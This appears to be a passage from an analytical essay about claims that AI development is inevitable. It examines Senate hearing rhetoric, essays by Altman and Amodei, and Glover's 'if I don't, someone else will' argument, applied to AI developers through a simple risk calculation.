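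It is harder to show that he got the idea from the witnesses. Senator Cory Booker also said that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, but he said it at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. The metaphor is common, and both men may have picked it up elsewhere. The study has better evidence that senators borrowed witnesses' claims about AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer, but added that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

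The senators also heard from people who wanted a pause. Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who testified at the second hearing, had signed the open letter of March 2023. Russell nevertheless told the senators that human-level AI might be worth $14 quadrillion, and called this "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach says the witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but only eight of the 21 on her own list belong purely to that category, and another five belong to it partly or used to. She gives typical examples of each belief but does not count how often people expressed it, so readers cannot tell whether senators talked this way more at the end than at the beginning.

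Blumenthal had ruled out a pause but still proposed fairly strict regulation, which is the combined view in practice. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Congress did not enact the proposal, and we cannot tell from the hearings alone whether a belief in inevitability contributed to that.

The belief that AI development is inevitable may have had more influence on which rules seemed reasonable. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", which she said meant rules for particular uses of AI rather than for "the technology itself". Someone who thinks development is inevitable will find this natural, because only use is left to regulate. But Montgomery's stated reason was that such rules would not hinder innovation, and a person can agree with her without being a determinist.

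Leach also finds it contradictory that the industry calls AI inevitable and yet so fragile that regulation could hold it back. The two claims would conflict if they were about the same thing, but the speaker usually means that somebody will build AI and that it might not be an American company. Dally, for example, worried about preserving the American lead. This position is consistent, but it turns a claim about AI into one about foreign competitors, which needs evidence about them.

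### Reading essays and manifestos for their effects

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two hopeful essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about a thousand words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (roughly ten times longer). Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both, despite their different styles. Each author distances himself from hype before making enormous promises, presents AI as the next step in human progress, mentions risks without letting them change his conclusion, and describes a future that seems to need companies like his, without presenting his own as a business.

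The second move matters most for inevitability. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and then writes of a path to the Intelligence Age. Barkett objects that a path exists before anyone decides to walk along it, so the image hides the investors and companies that made particular choices. These essays never mention other ways of developing AI, or developing it more slowly.

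This is a fair description of Altman's tone, but some of the evidence is weak. Altman wrote that compute, energy and "human will" pave the path, so he did not leave out choice altogether. Barkett also emphasizes Altman's phrase "deep learning worked", which seems an ordinary way to report that an experiment succeeded. The main passage from Amodei is about the rule of law and democracy rather than AI, and he says humanity was heading towards them "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

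In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of three texts, one each from MIRI, Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute. One question was whether the text leaves room for people to change AI's course. They then looked for similar assumptions in government policy. They think, for instance, that President Biden's 2023 order on AI treated progress as predictable because it used the amount of computing power in a training run as a trigger for regulation.

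A government could choose that trigger simply because computing power is easy to measure. A resemblance between a manifesto and a law also does not show that one influenced the other. The MIRI text dates from 2025, after both Biden's order and the EU's AI Act, although MIRI's ideas are much older. Oldenburg and Papyshev accept that they have not explained how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Barkett likewise says that close reading can show which persuasive techniques an essay uses but not whether they work.

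These studies provide good evidence that influential people talk about AI as if it were inevitable, but very little evidence about what effect this has. Researchers could test for an effect by telling some officials that AI is unstoppable and others that its pace is undecided, then comparing the laws the two groups support.

### Avoidable doom and inevitable AI

In January 2026 Amodei dismissed belief in inevitable doom as "false and self-fulfilling" but said the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable. By the same reasoning, believing that powerful AI is inevitable could presumably help to bring it about.

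A run on a sound bank happens only if people expect one, but an eclipse happens whatever people believe. If AI is more like the eclipse in this respect, Amodei's prediction is harmless. AI may be like the eclipse, because engineers do not have to think powerful AI is inevitable in order to build it, only that it is possible and worth the money.

The belief that AI is inevitable also affects people who might want to stop its development. Someone who is sure of doom will not bother with safety research, which is presumably why Amodei calls that belief self-fulfilling. Similarly, an official who is sure that AI is coming will not bother to negotiate a treaty against it. Treating the two beliefs differently is justified only if such a treaty would fail however hard people tried, and Amodei's argument for that depends on his doubts about enforcement. The fact that few governments have tried does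 not settle those doubts.

Amodei wants powerful AI to be built, so he has less reason to worry about the belief that nobody can stop it than about the belief in doom. In his view, a false belief in doom could deprive humanity of its future, while a false belief that nobody can stop AI would only discourage people from trying to stop it, which he considers a mistake. This explains why he warns only against the belief in doom, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that stopping might be right. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi complains that Amodei's warning against "doomerism" narrows the range of actions people will consider by dismissing those who speak plainly or sound strange.

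Still, talk of inevitability need not make readers give up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Philosophers have studied this excuse in the case of weapons. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 English essay, Glover (2003) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses it.

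Glover points out that if "someone else will do it if I don't" is a valid excuse, it excuses almost anything. There has always been somebody willing to be a hired killer or to supervise a gas chamber. Most people would not take the argument seriously in those cases, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as Glover does, will find it difficult to refute.

Glover first separates it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Imagine that 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a lunch of 100 beans. If every bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has plainly done harm. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each plate, no villager notices what any one bandit has done, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch.

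The same reasoning applies to an engineer who is one of thousands. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 engineers together add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. Divided equally, that is 80,000 expected deaths per engineer. "My part is tiny" is a poor excuse when the total is so large. But an engineer who says he is replaceable is making a different claim, that the total would be the same without him.

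Glover doesn't think it helps to ask, as people commonly do, what would happen if everyone behaved like that. The philosopher David Lyons pointed out that a full description of the scientist's action includes the fact that somebody equally qualified will take the job if he refuses. If every scientist in exactly that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if this one did. Applying the test without considering what others will do can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, even though it could be destroyed if it disarmed alone. Amodei has a similar worry about democracies that unilaterally stop building AI.

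Glover thinks looking at the side effects is more promising. The scientist could do something useful instead, whereas his replacement might not have done anything useful with the time. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he takes the job, and worse of it if he refuses on principle. Refusing also lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover focuses particularly on what he calls spirals, in which each person's action makes others more likely to do the same, as when people sell a falling currency. A company that joins an AI race can start such a spiral.

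Side effects do not always defeat the excuse. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of another job, whose refusal might influence nobody and leave his children poor. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, explains that for Glover an action that truly makes no difference is not wrong. But if people believed this, they would use it to justify all sorts of terrible behaviour, so Glover considers whether the doctrine should be kept from most people. That worry is reasonable, because when an AI executive uses the excuse in public, every rival can repeat it.

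### When a builder can be replaced

The excuse that somebody else would build it anyway is complete only if the other developer would build the same thing, just as safely and at the same time, and if nobody else would behave differently. Suppose a company that builds powerful AI creates a risk of catastrophe *a*. If it refuses, somebody else builds the AI with probability *r* and creates a risk *b*. By going ahead, the company changes the total risk by *a* − *rb*.

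If the chance that somebody else builds the AI (*r*) is 90 per cent and the risk if they do (*b*) is 10 per cent, the risk without the company is 9 per cent. An equally careless company adds one percentage point by going ahead. A more careful company, with a risk of 8 per cent, lowers the total by one point. But if its entry adds two points by making rivals hurry, it increases the risk as much as the careless company does. Even if somebody else is certain to build the AI eventually, a refusal that delays it by a year gives safety researchers another year.

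A careful developer can therefore claim that AI would come without it, but in a more dangerous form. This claim is consistent, but the developer needs to show that its safety work outweighs the extra pressure it puts on everyone else, and it is not a neutral judge of that.

Similar arguments about choosing a career have become less popular with people who once made them. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) discussed whether an altruist might do more good in a lucrative job than in an obviously virtuous one. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog describes his reasoning that somebody will take a Wall Street job anyway, so it is better if that person gives much of the salary away. The post objects that people who packaged mortgages into securities could not have undone the damage even by donating everything they had ever earned. This objection is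 incomplete, because an employee does not have to undo harm that would have happened without her. But it does show how much is at stake if the harm would not have happened without her.

The claim that someone else would take the job anyway is often wrong. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) explains why the careers organisation now gives this idea less weight. When someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often can't find a suitable substitute and leaves the position empty. Companies that offer enormous sums to individual AI researchers presumably don't think those researchers are easy to replace.

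80,000 Hours first used the argument that someone else would have done the same thing to reduce the credit people take for good deeds. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not saved 100 additional lives if another surgeon would have performed most of them. Likewise, if others would have built the technology nearly as fast, an AI company can disclaim some of the blame for the harm, but it should also give up much of the credit for any diseases the technology cures.

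The excuse that someone else would do it anyway also gets weaker as the speaker controls more of the possible replacements. A junior engineer controls none. The United States government can make rules for every company in its territory, so it cannot say that another American company would take over if one stopped. It can still point to China, but only after finding out what China would agree to.

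### Whether the speaker's interest matters

People who sell AI benefit when others believe it is unstoppable. Barkett mentions a simple explanation for the two essays from 2024, which is that talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and humanitarian language makes regulation less likely. Barkett calls this explanation incomplete but not wrong.

None of this shows that the claim is false, since people can benefit from a claim that is true. Barkett also says the point is not that Altman and Amodei are mistaken about AI. People with nothing to sell have made similar claims. Ellul hated the technical society he thought nobody could stop, and Bostrom argued in 2002 that bans on profitable technologies would probably fail, long before there was much of an AI industry to benefit.

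When people have a stake in an argument's conclusion, listeners have good reason to check the parts they would otherwise take on trust. The heads of AI companies know much more than most people about how simple the recipe for a model is and how far behind their rivals are. Their views on both subjects deserve attention, but these executives have no such advantage in predicting what voters will demand or what agreements two governments might sign.

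When an executive at a leading AI company says that the leading companies will never slow down, he is talking partly about his own decision. It is reasonable to ask him what he would do if the others agreed to wait.
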